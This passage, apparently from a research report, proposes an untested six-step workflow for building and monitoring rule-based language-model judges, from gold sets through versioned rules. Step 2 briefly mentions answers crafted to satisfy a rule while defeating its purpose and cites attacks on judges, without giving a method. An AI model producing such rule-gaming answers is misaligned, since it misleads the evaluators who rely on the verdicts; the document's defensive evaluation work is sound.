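Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole. Some of its steps have experimental support, and others are inferences from the studies above.

1. Build a gold set from random cases and known bad outputs, and keep part of it for testing edits. Experiments support including bad outputs, because judges miss so many of them, but how many to include is a matter of judgment. If several judges will vote, the same labels can calibrate the panel.

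2. Add targeted cases. These should include cases that divide judges from different companies and answers written to satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose. Zhang and colleagues' results support the first kind, and the attacks by Roy, Yang and their colleagues support the second. In those attacks, language models confirmed most of the faults, so having an expert read a sample of them is a sensible addition.

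3. Run the judge on a small batch, perhaps 10,000 cases, and let the expert revise the rule after reading some of the verdicts. The studies of criteria drift give a reason for this step, but the size of the batch is a guess. If the verdicts will train a model, a short training run belongs here too, because training changes the outputs that the judge sees.

4. Run the same batch without the rule. Roy and colleagues tested this comparison on human preferences, and it revealed that a plausible rubric had lowered accuracy. Using the changed verdicts to find misfires is an inference. If hardly any verdicts change, the rule may be unnecessary or the judge may be ignoring it, and a definition swap can help to tell which.

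5. Keep checking after the full run begins. An expert who reads 100 random verdicts a week needs 30 weeks to reach 3,000, so most of the reading should go to contested cases, with a smaller random sample for mistakes that all the judges share. The developer should also count recurring words, formats and answer lengths, because a habit like ChatGPT's goblins looks harmless in any single answer. This schedule is an inference.

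6. Give every version of the rule a number and change one thing at a time. Tai and Li, whose codebook edits reduced the targeted errors on new data, recorded the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the expected effect of each edit. They edited a rule only when the same problem recurred in most of the cases they reviewed. Storing the version of the rule and the name of the judge with every verdict is a further inference. It would let a developer who finds a faulty clause pick out the verdicts made under it and run them again.
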